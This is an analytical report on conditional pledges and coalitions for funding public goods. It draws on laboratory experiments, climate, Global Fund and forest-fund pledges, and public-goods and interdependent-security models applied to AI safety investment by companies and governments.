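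Requiring unanimity is the strictest kind of minimum participation rule, and other experiments have had mixed results on whether it raises contributions. According to Reischmann, Smith tested an auction for public goods in 1979 and 1980 in which every participant had to accept the result. The auction produced significantly more than free-riding would have, but no more than the alternatives once Smith counted the groups that failed to agree. Banks and colleagues ran similar games with and without the rule in 1988, and unanimity seemed to lower contributions overall. But Feige, Ehrhart and Krämer (2014), in *Voting on contributions to a threshold public goods game*, found that when groups had to reach an uncertain total, a binding unanimous vote raised significantly more than separate voluntary contributions.

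### Larger groups and a real fundraiser

Most of these groups had four or five members. According to Oechssler, an experiment by Casari, Ordaz Cuevas and Tavoni (2025) shows that conditional contributions also work in groups of up to 15. That would be enough for many agreements between governments or companies, but it is far fewer than the 1,000 people in Forethought's contract.

Oechssler also describes "Your contribution squared", a fundraiser for Ukraine that he organised with Georg Weizsäcker. A donor could promise €100, for example, on the condition that at least 100 people promised €100 or more. Anyone who had to pay €100 then knew it was part of a total of at least €10,000. The condition gets harder to meet as the donation grows, since a promise of €1,000 needs around 1,000 people willing to give that much.

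The fundraiser brought in more than €60,000, so real donors will give their own money on such terms. But it had no comparison group, so nobody can tell how much of this they would have given anyway.

### Who joins when joining is optional?

Conditional offers let a group exclude free-riding almost completely. Coalitions are different, because the members go ahead while others stay outside. Dannenberg, Lange and Sturm (2010), in *On the Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods*, compared several kinds of coalition in an experiment with 500 students. They played in fixed groups of ten for ten rounds, after two practice rounds. A player who contributed *q* earned

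*10Q − q²*,

where *Q* was the group's total. A selfish player would contribute 5, which would give everyone 475 if all ten did the same. The best plan for the group was for everyone to contribute 50 and earn 2,500. This is the FAO study's treaty example on a smaller scale, and the theory again predicts a coalition of three.

In two of the versions, players first decided whether to join, and the computer then set the members' contributions to either the amount best for the members as a group or half that amount. In a third version, each member proposed a minimum contribution, and the lowest proposal became binding on all members. A fourth applied the same rule to all ten players, who couldn't opt out.

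| Version | Average number of members | Average contribution, all rounds | Average contribution, last five rounds | Share of possible gain achieved, last five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary giving | – | 12.3 | 8.9 | 12% |
| Members contribute what is best for them jointly | 3.5 | 12.1 | 10.9 | 20% |
| Members contribute half of that | 3.2 | 8.5 | 7.9 | 11% |
| Lowest proposal binds members | 5.1 | 14.8 | 13.4 | 24% |
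| Lowest proposal binds all ten players | 10 | 22.1 | 27.5 | 58% |

The average of 3.5 members may be close to the predicted three partly by luck, although Dannenberg and colleagues treat it as a success for the theory. Almost as many people joined when the required contributions were halved, even though the theory then predicts six members. In that version, a selfish player facing a coalition of three would earn 600 by joining and 550 by staying out, if the other outsiders gave 5 each. About a third of the players joined under either set of terms, and those who joined in one round tended to join again in the next.

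These results also count against Colombo and colleagues' idea that a treaty can attract more members by asking less of them. Modest terms did, however, attract members when the members set the terms themselves. In the third version, players learned how many had joined before proposing a minimum, so joining didn't commit them to a particular amount. Each extra member lowered the binding minimum by about 7 percentage points, relative to what would have been best for the coalition. Players were also less likely to join after a round with demanding terms.

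The last row of the table covers a rule much like that of MacKay and colleagues, under which selfish players should propose the full amount. Some groups did reach the best outcome, but in others a few players kept proposing low minimums, which held everyone's contributions down. Still, no other version came close to this rule's results in the later rounds, partly because nobody could opt out.

### Do people refuse to carry free-riders?

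Experiments by Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl let players set up an institution to punish members who didn't contribute. According to a summary by Dannenberg and colleagues, players were able to create institutions that raised contributions, but were less likely to do so if some of the group tried to free-ride.

The payoffs help explain why. With a return of 0.4 and a running cost of 2, three members would each gain only about 3.3 points by going ahead, while an outsider would gain 24. People who dislike being taken advantage of may be willing to give up 3.3 points to prevent that.

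If five actors resent a sixth that refuses to sign, their threat to stop paying is more believable than the theory suggests, and the sixth has more reason to sign. But the same resentment can destroy a partial coalition that would have made its members better off.

Buso and colleagues observed both tendencies in a cost-sharing game. Their 96 students played 12 rounds in groups that changed between rounds. Some played in groups of three, where each point contributed returned 0.6 points to every member, and others in groups of four, where it returned 0.4. Players had 25 points and could contribute between 5 and 20. They first decided whether to join a partnership whose members split the total cost of their contributions equally. Each member then chose how much to contribute.

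In a partnership of three in the larger groups, contributing another point costs a member a third of a point and returns 0.4 points, so members gain by contributing as much as possible, even though they haven't promised any particular amount. In a partnership of two, another point costs a member half a point and returns only 0.4, so a selfish member would contribute the minimum. The theory therefore predicts a partnership of three.

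| Partnership size, groups of four | How often it occurred | Average contribution by members | Average contribution by outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| No partnership | 24% | – | 8.1 |
| 2 | 33% | 14.9 | 7.8 |
| 3 | 26% | 16.0 | 6.5 |
| 4 | 17% | 15.1 | – |

The predicted partnership formed only about a quarter of the time. If two others had joined, the last player's decision was pivotal, and players in that position were willing to join 64% of the time. If three had joined, a selfish player would stay out, but players were still willing to join 65% of the time. Being pivotal therefore made almost no difference, although it is central to the theory, and players didn't learn to respond to it over the 12 rounds.

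Some players refused to support free-riders. In the groups of three, nearly 10% of plans were to join only if everyone earlier in the order had joined. About 25% were to join regardless of what others did, and 8% were never to join.

In the groups of four, partnership members contributed about twice as much as outsiders, even in partnerships of two, where this cost them money. But the partnership may not have caused all of the difference, because players who were keener to join also contributed more. Comparison groups without the option of a partnership would have helped to separate the partnership's effect from the players' keenness, but Buso and colleagues didn't run any.

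### Repetition and equal stakes

Repetition alone can't explain why Reischmann's groups did so well, because the groups that gave voluntarily also played 20 rounds together and their contributions fell. But the conditional offers made little difference at first, so they needed repetition to work. Funders who negotiate one agreement every few years may not get ten chances to adjust their offers, but they can talk beforehand, which the players couldn't.

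Equal payoffs also made it easier to find a deal. In the experiments by Reischmann, Gürdal, Dannenberg, Buso and their colleagues, everyone in a group who benefited from a contribution got the same amount from it, and everyone had the same sum to spend, so equal contributions were an obvious solution. Heitzig's three countries had unequal costs and benefits, so they had no such obvious solution. Dannenberg and colleagues suspect that differences like these help explain why real treaties based on the lowest common denominator are often weak. Reischmann's experiments included a mild test of inequality, in which some players got nothing from the project, and even there a quarter of the outcomes were inefficient.

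### Making people pay

In most of these experiments, a computer deducted whatever a player had promised. Players could promise little or nothing, but they couldn't break a promise. The results therefore show what people do when they can rely on conditional promises, but provide little evidence about whether people would keep those promises without an enforcer.

A deposit is one possible substitute. Suppose each of the six actors must give a third party 7 before the agreement starts. If any of them doesn't, the third party returns the deposits it has received. If all six do, each gets its 7 back once it pays the promised 10. An actor that doesn't pay saves 6, as in the original example, but loses its deposit of 7, so it is better off paying regardless of what the others do. The agreement needs all six deposits, so each actor is also pivotal when deciding whether to make one.

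The deposit can be smaller than the contribution, which is useful if the contribution is something an actor can't hand over in advance, such as several years of its staff's work. But somebody has to check that the work was done, and the actors have to trust the third party to return or keep each deposit as agreed.

Dannenberg and colleagues propose a deposit scheme for their lowest-proposal rule. Each player would deposit enough to cover its own proposal, immediately get back the part above the binding minimum, and recover the rest by contributing. They cite Gerber and Wichardt's *Providing Public Goods in the Absence of Strong Institutions* (2009) for a way to implement this. They didn't test deposits, because the computer in their experiment already enforced the minimum.

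There is some evidence that enforcement is harder when the players have to arrange it. McEvoy, Murphy and colleagues (2008) let coalition members break their commitments, and also let them pay for an outside enforcer. Dannenberg and colleagues report that enforcement paid for by members should in theory have raised contributions, but lowered them on average.

Higher contributions don't always leave a group better off. *Climate clubs in the laboratory* (Casari and Tavoni, 2024) tested a simplified version of William Nordhaus's proposal for a club of countries that penalises non-members. The club increased cooperation compared with an ordinary public goods game but didn't increase the players' total surplus.

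## What became of governments' conditional pledges of money and effort?

In most of these experiments, the computer also decided whether the players had met a condition. Governments usually judge this for themselves, and some of them word their conditions loosely. The following three offers all depended on what other contributors would do:

| Offer | Condition on others | Who judges | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
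| European Union (2007): cut emissions by 30% instead of 20% by 2020, compared with 1990 | Other developed countries commit to "comparable" cuts, and more advanced developing countries contribute "adequately" | The EU | The EU kept its target at 20% |
| United States (2003): pay into the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria | The American share of all contributions is at most 33% | The US government, from the fund's accounts | The cap has sometimes held back American money |
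| Norway (2025): lend up to $3 billion to a tropical forest fund | The fund raises at least $10 billion by the end of 2026, with at most 20% from Norway | The Norwegian government and parliament | Undecided, with about $8.4 billion pledged by mid-November 2026 |

### What counts as comparable effort?

The EU promised to cut emissions by 20% whatever others did and by 30% if its condition was met, so only the last 10 percentage points were conditional. Those points amounted to more than half a billion tonnes of emissions a year. *Improving International Climate Policy via Mutually Conditional Binding Commitments* points out that countries that already act unconditionally have less left to offer.

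Whether pledges were "comparable" also depended on the base year. Before the Copenhagen climate summit in December 2009, the United States offered to cut its emissions by about 17% from their 2005 level. The EU had unconditionally promised a 20% cut from 1990, but its emissions had already fallen by 2005, so its pledge amounted to a cut of only about 14% from 2005, less than the American offer. Measured from 1990, the American offer was a cut of only about 4%.

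The European Commission suggested taking account of income per person, emissions per unit of economic output, and past trends in emissions and population. But the EU's leaders never adopted a formula for how much another government had to cut, so a government that wanted the extra 10 points from Europe couldn't know what it had to do to get them.

The summit produced no binding targets, and in 2010 the Commission concluded that other countries clearly hadn't met the conditions. There is little sign that the offer changed anybody's plans. The American figure of 17% matched the target in a climate bill the House of Representatives had passed months earlier, which suggests it came from domestic politics.

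Other governments also had reason to doubt that the EU would withhold its larger cut if they did not act. In July 2010, the British, French and German environment or energy ministers called for the EU to cut emissions by 30% without waiting for other countries. By 2020, the EU's emissions were more than 30% below their 1990 level, partly because of the pandemic.

Australia made a similar offer, but in this case an independent government adviser, the Climate Change Authority, checked whether the conditions were met. The government promised to cut emissions by 5% from their 2000 level, and by 15% or 25% if other countries did enough. In 2014 the Authority concluded that others had done enough to justify going beyond 5% and recommended at least 15%. The government was free to ignore this advice and kept the target at 5%.

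### Conditions that ask for aid

Many national plans under the Paris Agreement contain two targets, one that the country will meet alone and a stronger one that depends on help. Indonesia's 2016 plan, for example, promised to keep its 2030 emissions 29% below their expected level, or up to 41% below with international support. Pauw and colleagues found in 2020 that most of the 168 plans they examined were at least partly conditional on support such as finance or technology.

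*Improving International Climate Policy via Mutually Conditional Binding Commitments*, by contrast, states that very few plans use conditions and that most of those conditions are too vague to have much effect. The two descriptions are compatible if the second is about conditions on other countries' own emissions cuts. A country that will cut more if others cut more is offering to share the cost of a public good, whereas Indonesia offers in its plan to supply more of the good if somebody else pays.

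Some plans mix the two. Mexico's 2015 plan offered to reduce emissions further under a global agreement that covered a carbon price, cheap finance and technology transfer, among other things. No international body rules on whether such conditions have been met. When a plan doesn't specify how much money is required, donors have no definite offer to accept.

The UN Environment Programme estimated in 2024 that the unconditional targets would bring global emissions in 2030 about 4% below their 2019 level, and that including the conditional targets would bring them about 10% below. The additional cut is what countries have offered to make, and the estimate doesn't show how much aid those offers have attracted.

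Donors who cooperate may end up paying more for the same project. Bayer and Urpelainen (2012), in *Funding Global Public Goods*, model a country that names its price for a project and two donors that can fund it jointly. In a simplified version, the project costs the country 4 and is worth 10 to each donor. A donor acting alone would pay at most 10, while the two together would pay up to 20. If each donor has a probability *p* of being unable to pay for political reasons, asking for 20 works only if both can pay, and asking for 10 works if at least one can. The country does better by asking for 20 if

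*16(1 − p)² > 6(1 − p²)*,

which is true when *p* is below about 45%. The donors then gain nothing, whereas at a price of 10 they could have split the bill and gained 5 each. Bayer and Urpelainen conclude that even donors who care about the good have a reason to oppose joint funding, unless it comes with a firm upper limit on the money.

The paper's real-world example is Ecuador, which asked for $3.6 billion to leave the oil under Yasuní National Park in the ground. The paper describes the deal as a large payment from a group of donors, but only about $13 million had arrived when Ecuador's president abandoned the plan in 2013. The case is therefore better evidence of how hard it is to get donors to pay at all.

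### A cap on the American share

The American rule on the Global Fund is much more precise than the EU's offer. A 2003 law limited US contributions to 33% of the total from all sources, and Congress later extended it. The United States can give at most about $1 for every $2 from other donors. Anyone can check the arithmetic, and the condition doesn't require any particular donor to take part.

When the cap limits what the United States gives, it works like a matching offer, because another dollar from Germany, say, releases about 50 cents from the United States. If the United States wants to give less than the cap allows, the extra dollar doesn't increase its contribution.

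The cap held back about $88 million in the 2004 budget year. In 2022, the United States pledged $6 billion towards a funding round that raised about $15.7 billion, but under the cap the other donors' $9.7 billion released only about $4.8 billion of the American money. Britain had cut its pledge from £1.4 billion to £1 billion, even though the cut also reduced what the United States could give.

If the United States would otherwise have paid the full $6 billion, the cap cost the fund about $1.2 billion. In that case, it was worthwhile only if it led other donors to give at least that much more, or about an eighth of what they gave. It is hard to know whether it did. But the United States might have offered less without the cap, because Congress wanted other countries to pay their share. A condition can lead a funder to give more by making the payment easier to defend at home.

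### Norway's forest loan

Brazil launched the Tropical Forest Forever Facility in November 2025. The fund plans to borrow from governments and private investors, invest the money mostly in bonds, and pay part of the profit to countries that keep their tropical forests. The Norwegian Government (2025) offered to lend the fund up to $3 billion by 2035, which the fund would repay by 2075.

Norway changed the main condition of its $3 billion pledge to a forest fund within days. Carvalho and Sousa, in *Norway pledges $3B for forest fund, with conditions*, reported that the fund had to secure at least $9.8 billion from other donors. Norway edited the condition in its announcement on 10 November to require the fund to raise $10 billion, without specifying that all of it must come from others. If Norway provides its maximum share of 20%, other donors need to give only $8 billion.

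Donors had announced about $6.8 billion by June 2026, according to the Norwegian Government's *Q&A Tropical Forest Forever Facility (TFFF)*. Britain, the Netherlands and Canada have since made pledges. In Energi og Klima's *Milliarder til verdens regnskoger* of 18 November, Norway's climate minister put the total at about $8.4 billion, which seems to leave a gap of $1.6 billion.

The real gap is larger. The June total adds up only if it includes all $3 billion from Norway, and the November total appears to include it too. That leaves about $5.4 billion from everyone else. Since Norway won't provide more than a fifth of the total, it can lend at most a quarter of what the others give:

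| Situation | From others | Most that Norway can lend | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-November 2026 | $5.4bn | $1.35bn | $6.75bn |
| Others add $1.6bn | $7bn | $1.75bn | $8.75bn |
| Others reach $8bn | $8bn | $2bn | $10bn |
| Norway lends the full amount | $12bn | $3bn | $15bn |

The others therefore need to find another $2.6 billion by 31 December for the fund to have $10 billion it can use under Norway's terms. If they find only $1.6 billion, the pledges will total $10 billion, but the 20% limit will reduce Norway's loan and leave the fund with less than that. Carbon Brief's *Forest funding pledges fall short* (2026) quotes Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, as offering up to 20% of the initial $10 billion, which would be $2 billion.

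The pledges also differ in how firm they are. Carbon Brief reports that Indonesia will invest its $1 billion once Brazil moves forward with its own contribution. *Tomorrow's Tropical Forests Forever Facility meeting is shrouded in secrecy* (reddmonitor, 2026) reports that Germany's government couldn't say where its money would come from or when it would pay. *Canadá promete até US$ 400 milhões ao TFFF* (Exame, 2026) reports that Canada hasn't said whether its money is a loan, capital or a guarantee. Norway's condition doesn't specify whether an announcement is enough or donors must have signed or paid.

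### Who decides if the risk is acceptable?

Norway also requires a sustainable funding model with an acceptable level of risk, and approval from its parliament. Other donors can't meet either condition by giving more. Suppose one last dollar from them would bring the total to the required level, so that Norway would give $2 billion if its other conditions were met. If they think there is an even chance that Norway will refuse anyway, the expected contribution from Norway is only $1 billion.

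This doubt is reasonable. The fund would repay its governments after its private investors, so the governments would bear losses first. According to reddmonitor, the fund needs its bonds to earn between 7% and 8.25% a year, while bonds held by Norway's sovereign wealth fund have averaged 3.85% since 1998. The forest fund plans to buy riskier bonds, which can pay more but also lose more.

Norway's Conservative Party asked what the condition about the funding model legally required. The finance ministry answered that the model should produce the highest possible return within an acceptable level of risk, according to Amland (2026), *Norwegian government heads for a risky parliamentary showdown on TFFF*. This answer gives the fund and other donors no figure to aim for. In November, the climate minister was still working to clarify the risk.

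The government has promised to return to parliament once it considers the conditions met. Amland reports that all four opposition parties opposed the loan in June, so the minority government would need support from all four of the smaller parties that back its budget. Norway has led the fund with Brazil since April, according to the Norwegian Government's *Norway joins Brazil in leading innovative rainforest fund*. This puts Norway in a good position to improve the funding model, but it also means Norway is helping to design the model it will have to judge.

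If the fund falls slightly short at the end of December, Norway could extend the deadline, but donors would then find it hard to take the next one seriously. If Norway refuses, a fund it helps to lead will lose its largest backer.

### Did Norway's condition attract other donors?

Brazil and Indonesia announced their pledges before Norway did, and France joined at about the same time. Everyone else has since promised roughly $2.8 billion. The condition probably attracted no more than that, and some of those donors would surely have paid without it.

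Carvalho and Sousa report that two days before Norway's announcement, Brazil's finance minister had named $10 billion as a realistic total for 2026. Donors who wanted to help the fund reach that amount might have been responding to either country, so the $10 billion threshold doesn't help to separate Norway's influence from Brazil's.

Canada's pledge is the best evidence of an effect. According to Exame, Prime Minister Mark Carney said that the money would help the fund reach the fundraising targets it needed to start work. But Exame's sources said that American tariffs had delayed Canada's decision, so the timing depended partly on something unrelated to the fund. At a forest summit on 11 November, seven weeks before the deadline, no new government pledged money. Carbon Brief counted only $88 million in new money, all from philanthropies.

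Budget papers could provide better evidence if they showed a government had raised its pledge because of Norway's terms. A late rush of pledges that stopped as soon as the total reached $10 billion would also suggest that the threshold mattered. Researchers could compare these pledges with the same donors' pledges to similar funds that had no such condition, though donors may like some funds more than others.

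Some of Norway's own money isn't new either. Usher (2025), in *OECD considers ODA-eligibility of giant Norwegian pledge to Brazil forest fund*, reports that half of the $3 billion would come from Norway's existing rainforest programme, which could lose more than a third of its resources. If Norway lent $2 billion and took half of it from the same programme, only $1 billion would be new money for forests.

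## What kind of public good is safety investment?

Donations to the forest fund are interchangeable, because a dollar from Canada buys as much as a dollar from Britain. Payments in the six-actor example were also interchangeable. Much of what people call safety investment works differently. If one company leaves a dangerous AI model unguarded, five others can't make up for it, and once somebody has solved a research problem, nobody gains by paying to solve it again.

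### Research, precautions and restraint

A company can invest in safety by doing research that anyone can use, by taking precautions with its own systems, or by holding back from something risky.

Published research is the closest to a classic public good such as a lighthouse. If a company works out how to tell when an AI model is lying and publishes the method, its competitors can use it for free. The company benefits too, but only as one user among many. Even so, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) points to some research results that developers would want to share widely out of self-interest.

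Companies that take precautions, such as testing a product before release and protecting it from thieves, get much of the benefit themselves. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models competing businesses, such as travel agencies, that use one provider's AI model and lose money when it gives customers bad advice. These businesses generally spend more on safety than would maximise their industry's profits, because a business with fewer accidents takes sales from its rivals. The provider may spend too little, because its fees don't capture the full benefit. Tsoy's model covers everyday errors but leaves out catastrophes and harm to people who aren't customers, such as those who appear in fake intimate images. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes harm to such third parties as a market failure, because the company doesn't bear it.

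Restraint means delaying or giving up a risky activity, such as training a more powerful model. The actor loses income, and most of the benefit goes to others. In Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), a catastrophe at any AI lab destroys what every lab stands to gain. A lab that slows down can lower this risk for every lab, but it considers only its own share of the benefit, which is a third if there are three equal labs. It may also fall behind its competitors.

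### Total, best and weakest effort

In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer classified public goods by how people's efforts combine. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* illustrates the distinction with city walls. If a wall's strength depends on all the work that goes into it, total effort matters. If attackers can climb over the lowest section, the weakest effort matters. If a city has several walls and only the highest one counts, the best effort matters.

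The six-actor example has so far been about total effort. For a best-effort version, suppose that one project costing 10 gives every actor 4, and a second project adds nothing. For a weakest-effort version, suppose that every actor gets 24 if all six pay 10, and nothing otherwise. If only A, B and C take part, sharing the cost of the single project in the best-effort case, the results are:

| What matters | A, B and C each net | D, E and F each net | Total gain | Largest possible gain |
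|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total effort | 2 | 12 | 42 | 84 |
| Best effort | 0.67 | 4 | 14 | 14 |
| Weakest effort | −10 | 0 | −30 | 84 |

In the best-effort case, each of the three partners pays 3.33 for a benefit of 4. Two partners would each pay 5 and lose 1, so the smallest profitable coalition still has three members. But this coalition achieves all the safety that is possible. D, E and F free-ride, but their money wouldn't make anybody safer.

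If a single actor valued the project at more than 10, it would pay for all of it. AI Impacts (2016) used Barrett's classification of global public goods to class the technical problem of controlling superintelligent AI as this kind of good, alongside asteroid defence. It expected governments to make a substantial attempt at the problem if they weren't racing each other. That may be too hopeful about research, because nobody knows in advance which project will succeed, and several attempts may be better than one.

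In the weakest-effort case, A, B and C waste 30. If all six pay, each nets 14, and any actor that stopped paying would get 0. Nobody can free-ride, so all six will pay without binding promises if each expects the others to. But they may also all pay nothing, because an actor that paid alone would lose 10. A conditional agreement removes that risk, but it must not take effect until all six sign, because five actors paying without the sixth would waste their money.

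An actor can still take advantage of the others by claiming that it can't afford to pay. If the other five covered F's share, they would each pay 12 and net 12, while F would net 24. The five would still be better off than with no protection, so F has a reason to claim that it can't pay.

Varian also considers cases where some people value the good more than others. Suppose three programmers maintain a computer system and, if working alone, would spend 3, 5 and 8 hours a week on its security. If security depends on their total effort, the programmer who values it most works 8 hours and the others do nothing. If it depends on the smallest effort, nobody works more than 3 hours, because any extra work would be wasted.

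The order of decisions matters too. When security depends on total effort, a programmer who decides first can commit to doing nothing and leave the work to somebody who cares less. Varian finds that deciding in turn never improves security in this case and sometimes reduces it. When security depends on the weakest effort, the first programmer can safely choose 3 hours, knowing that the others will match it. A public promise to act first is therefore more useful for precautions of this second kind than for research.

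Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested the theory on people who decided in turn how much to contribute. As the theory predicts, participants free-rode least when the smallest contribution determined how much of the good was provided, and most when the largest did.

### How much harm can one careless actor do?

Writers on AI often say that safety depends on the weakest effort. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) warns that a network of AI agents may be only as secure as its least secure component, so it isn't enough for the major companies to follow the rules. The *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025 Opening Remarks* say that bad actors will look for the most vulnerable model, so for many risks "we're only as safe as the least safe model". *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) says that companies are tempted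 to free-ride on their competitors' security.

The weakest-effort description fits misuse well, because an attacker can choose a target. Accidents are different, since they don't seek out the least careful company. Suppose that an accident at any of six companies would harm everyone, and that precautions remove a company's own risk completely. The following table compares two levels of accident risk with an attacker who always finds an unprotected company:

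| Companies taking precautions | Chance of disaster, 5% accident risk at each careless company | Chance of disaster, 50% accident risk at each careless company | Chance of disaster, attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26% | 98% | 100% |
| 3 | 14% | 88% | 100% |
| 5 | 5% | 50% | 100% |
| 6 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Suppose there are six companies, their risks are independent, and careful companies have no accidents. If each careless company has a 5% chance of an accident, three companies becoming careful nearly halves the chance of at least one accident. Safety is then close to a total-effort good, so a partial coalition is well worth having. If the chance is 50% each, the first three companies to become careful reduce the overall risk only a little, and the last one reduces it the most. Showing that a partial coalition is useless against AI accidents therefore requires an estimate of how likely each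 careless company is to have one, not just the observation that a single accident would be a disaster.

### When other people's carelessness makes precautions less worthwhile

In 1988 terrorists checked in a bag containing a bomb at an airport in Malta. The bag travelled through Frankfurt to London, and nobody inspected it in either city before it went onto Pan Am flight 103, which exploded over Lockerbie in Scotland. Pan Am couldn't have stopped the bomb by carefully screening every bag that its own passengers checked in.

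Kunreuther and Heal (2003), in *Interdependent Security*, use this case to introduce a more general problem, in which each actor's risk depends on its own precautions and on those of others. In their model, two airlines decide whether to screen the bags they check in. Screening costs *c*, and a bomb on an airline's plane costs it *L*. An airline that doesn't screen has a probability *p* of loading a bomb that explodes on its own plane, and a probability *q* of passing one to the other airline. Screening removes the risk from an airline's own bags but not from transferred ones. An airline's expected cost is therefore:

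| | Other airline screens | Other airline doesn't screen |
|---|---|---|
| This airline screens | *c* | *c + qL* |
| This airline doesn't screen | *pL* | *pL + (1 − p)qL* |

If the other airline screens, screening is worthwhile when *c* is below *pL*. If the other doesn't, *c* must be below *p(1 − q)L*. The second limit is lower because a second bomb does no further damage to a plane that has already blown up. With probability *q*, a transferred bomb would destroy the plane anyway, and the money spent on screening would have been wasted. When

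*p(1 − q)L < c < pL*,

there are two equilibria, one in which both airlines screen and one in which neither does.

Suppose that *L* is 100, *p* is 0.2, *q* is 0.3 and *c* is 17. The two limits are then 14 and 20, and the expected costs are:

| | Other airline screens | Other airline doesn't screen |
|---|---|---|
| This airline screens | 17 | 47 |
| This airline doesn't screen | 20 | 44 |

Both airlines would rather screen and pay 17 each than not screen and face an expected cost of 44 each. But if neither screens, an airline that started screening alone would raise its own cost to 47. It should screen only if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do the same.

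Such an agreement needs very little enforcement, because once each airline expects the other to screen, cheating would raise an airline's own cost from 17 to 20. In the original six-actor example, by contrast, a signer could save 6 by breaking its promise.

But if screening cost 25, each airline would do better not to screen, whatever the other did, even though both would still be better off if both screened. This is the Prisoner's Dilemma again, and the airlines would need binding conditional commitments. Kunreuther and Heal suggest that an industry association could have persuaded airlines to screen voluntarily, but they note that airlines had asked the government to pay. That request is weak evidence that screening cost more than *pL*, since most companies would like the government to cover their costs.

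Applied to AI, the model implies that a developer has less reason to prevent a disaster of its own when it expects a competitor to cause one, at least if it cares only about its own losses. Those losses can include the public's trust, which careful companies could lose along with the careless one after a disaster like the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that an insurance mandate could increase AI companies' profits by helping them avoid such a disaster.

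### Partners who bring in the rest

A bomb can destroy only one plane, but a virus can spread from one computer to every other computer on a network. Kunreuther and Heal therefore find that careless neighbours discourage precautions much more in computer security, especially in large networks. Suppose that *L*, *p* and *c* are the same as before, and that each unprotected computer has a 5% chance of infecting each of the others. If *m* of the other computers are unprotected, protecting one's own is worth

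*20 × 0.95ᵐ*.

| Other computers unprotected | Value of protecting one's own |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20 |
| 3 | 17.1 |
| 4 | 16.3 |
| 5 | 15.5 |
| 50 | 1.5 |

Suppose six owners have one computer each, and protection costs 17 per computer. If nobody is protected, protection is worth less than 17 to each owner, so nobody buys it. But if two of them buy it, each of the other four faces only three other unprotected computers. Protection is then worth 17.1 to each of those four, so they buy it too, and everyone's expected cost falls from about 38 to 17.

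A and B form a tipping set, a group whose investment makes it worthwhile for all the others to invest. They are natural partners for a conditional agreement, which needs no commitment from the other four. In this example, their investment makes protection more valuable to everybody else, whereas the payments by A, B and C in the original six-actor example gave the others no new reason to pay.

A second paper, *Interdependent Security* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2004), shows that when actors differ, the smallest tipping set consists of those whose carelessness does the most harm to others. This result assumes, among other things, that a careless actor poses the same risk to each of the others. The paper also proves that the tipping set that costs the least to persuade is one of the smallest. In its example, three airlines each face a loss of 1,000 from a bomb, and airline 3 is three times as likely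 as the others to pass one on.

| Airline | Cost of screening | Value of screening if nobody else screens | Expected cost if nobody screens | Expected cost if all three screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85 | 63 | 433 | 85 |
| 2 | 85 | 63 | 433 | 85 |
| 3 | 200 | 162 | 352 | 200 |

If airline 3 starts screening, screening becomes worth at least 90 to each of the other two, so they start too. A payment of just over 38 would persuade airline 3 to go first, even if it expected nobody to follow. Paying each airline enough to start on its own would cost about 82. Airlines 1 and 2 could easily afford to pay airline 3, since each stands to save 348.

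But once the other two airlines screen, screening is worth exactly 200 to airline 3, the same as its cost. If the cost rose even slightly, airline 3 would want to stop, so the other airlines should make it promise, bindingly, to keep screening in return for their money.

The example suggests that the best partner to name may be the most dangerous actor, even if others are much keener to sign. An agreement among AI developers that are already careful wouldn't tip others into investing in safety, because it wouldn't reduce the risk that those others face. The most dangerous developer may also be the hardest to persuade. Neither paper tests its theory on real companies, and using either theory to choose partners in AI would require estimating how much risk each developer creates for the others.

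Tipping also depends on the kind of investment. Heal and Kunreuther show that tipping can't happen if a precaution completely protects whoever takes it, as a perfect vaccine would. As more people get vaccinated, an unvaccinated person has less to fear. Similarly, an airline that checks transferred bags as well as its own, as El Al did, no longer depends on other airlines' screening.

Research can't tip others into investing either. Suppose two labs can each spend 10 on a safety problem, each with an independent 50% chance of solving it, and a published solution is worth 30 to each lab. If only one lab tries, its attempt is worth an expected 15 to it. A second attempt helps only if the first fails, so it is worth 7.5 to the lab making it, less than the 10 it costs. Only one lab therefore tries, and the two labs' combined expected gain after costs is 20, although it would be 25 if both tried.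 A coalition that funds research should expect outsiders to do less of it, while a coalition that takes precautions may lead outsiders to take more.

### Is AI safety a global public good?

*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) applies all three of Hirshleifer's categories to AI. It describes shared standards for assessing safety as a total-effort good, since developers could otherwise move to countries with looser rules. Basic safeguards and monitoring are weakest-effort goods, because unsafe development anywhere could endanger everyone. Breakthroughs in areas such as formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to check how a system behaves, are best-effort goods.

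They also distinguish safety itself from the tools that produce it. Nobody can easily exclude a country from the benefits of fewer AI disasters, but a company can patent a testing tool or keep it secret.

One problem Blomquist and colleagues see with calling AI safety a global public good is that the few companies and governments that develop the most advanced AI may feel less pressure to act if safety is everybody's responsibility. This objection is strongest for precautions and restraint, because a developer that releases a dangerous model creates the danger itself, whereas nobody creates the dangers that a lighthouse guards against. Asking others to share the cost of the developer's precautions might reward it for being careless.

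Calling safety a public good could also discourage private research. A company that has to pay for safety research but give away its discoveries may do less of it. A conditional agreement could help, though outsiders would still benefit for free.

Poorer countries may instead object that they had little part in creating the risks, and that safety rules written elsewhere could delay their access to useful technology. Blomquist and colleagues compare this with climate negotiations, in which developing countries feared that limits on emissions would hold back their industries. Asking every country to contribute the same amount to a fund would probably meet the same resistance.

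The hardest problem may be that safety research can make AI more powerful. A better understanding of how a model works can help its developers supervise it, but it can also help them build a riskier one. A government may therefore refuse to share such research with a rival, even if sharing would make both countries safer. Companies can also present ordinary product improvements as safety work, so members of an agreement that counts spending on "safety" might end up paying for something else.

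Blomquist and colleagues list some work that is easier to separate, including tools for detecting harmful content, shutdown mechanisms and plans for responding to incidents. These would be good candidates for a first agreement, because a company can share an incident plan without helping a competitor build a stronger model.

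## What changes when non-payers can be shut out of the benefits?

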